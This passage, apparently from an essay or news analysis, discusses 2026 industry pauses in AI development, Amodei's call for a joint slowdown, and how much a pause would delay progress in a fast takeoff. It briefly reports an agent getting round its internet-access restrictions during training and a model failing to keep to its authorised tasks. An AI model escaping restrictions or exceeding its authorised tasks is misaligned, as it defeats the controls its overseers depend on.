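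- In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI paused training and much other work with its most capable models. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

Amodei went further on 12 September and called on the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR, which was inside Anthropic at the time, found that the company was moving twice as fast as the year before.

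That isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since Amodei had asked for a joint slowdown and a company that stops alone may fall behind. But it shows that voluntary restraint had done little to slow overall progress by October. The companies' pauses were short and aimed at particular dangers, such as agents escaping their restrictions. Even stopping all progress for two weeks would lose only about 4% of a year's progress, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

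However, the faster progress becomes, the more of it a pause would delay. At sixty times the old speed, a two-week pause would delay what used to be more than two years' worth of progress. A company or government that could detect the acceleration in time would therefore have much more influence over a fast takeoff than these first pauses suggest, provided it could make its competitors stop too.
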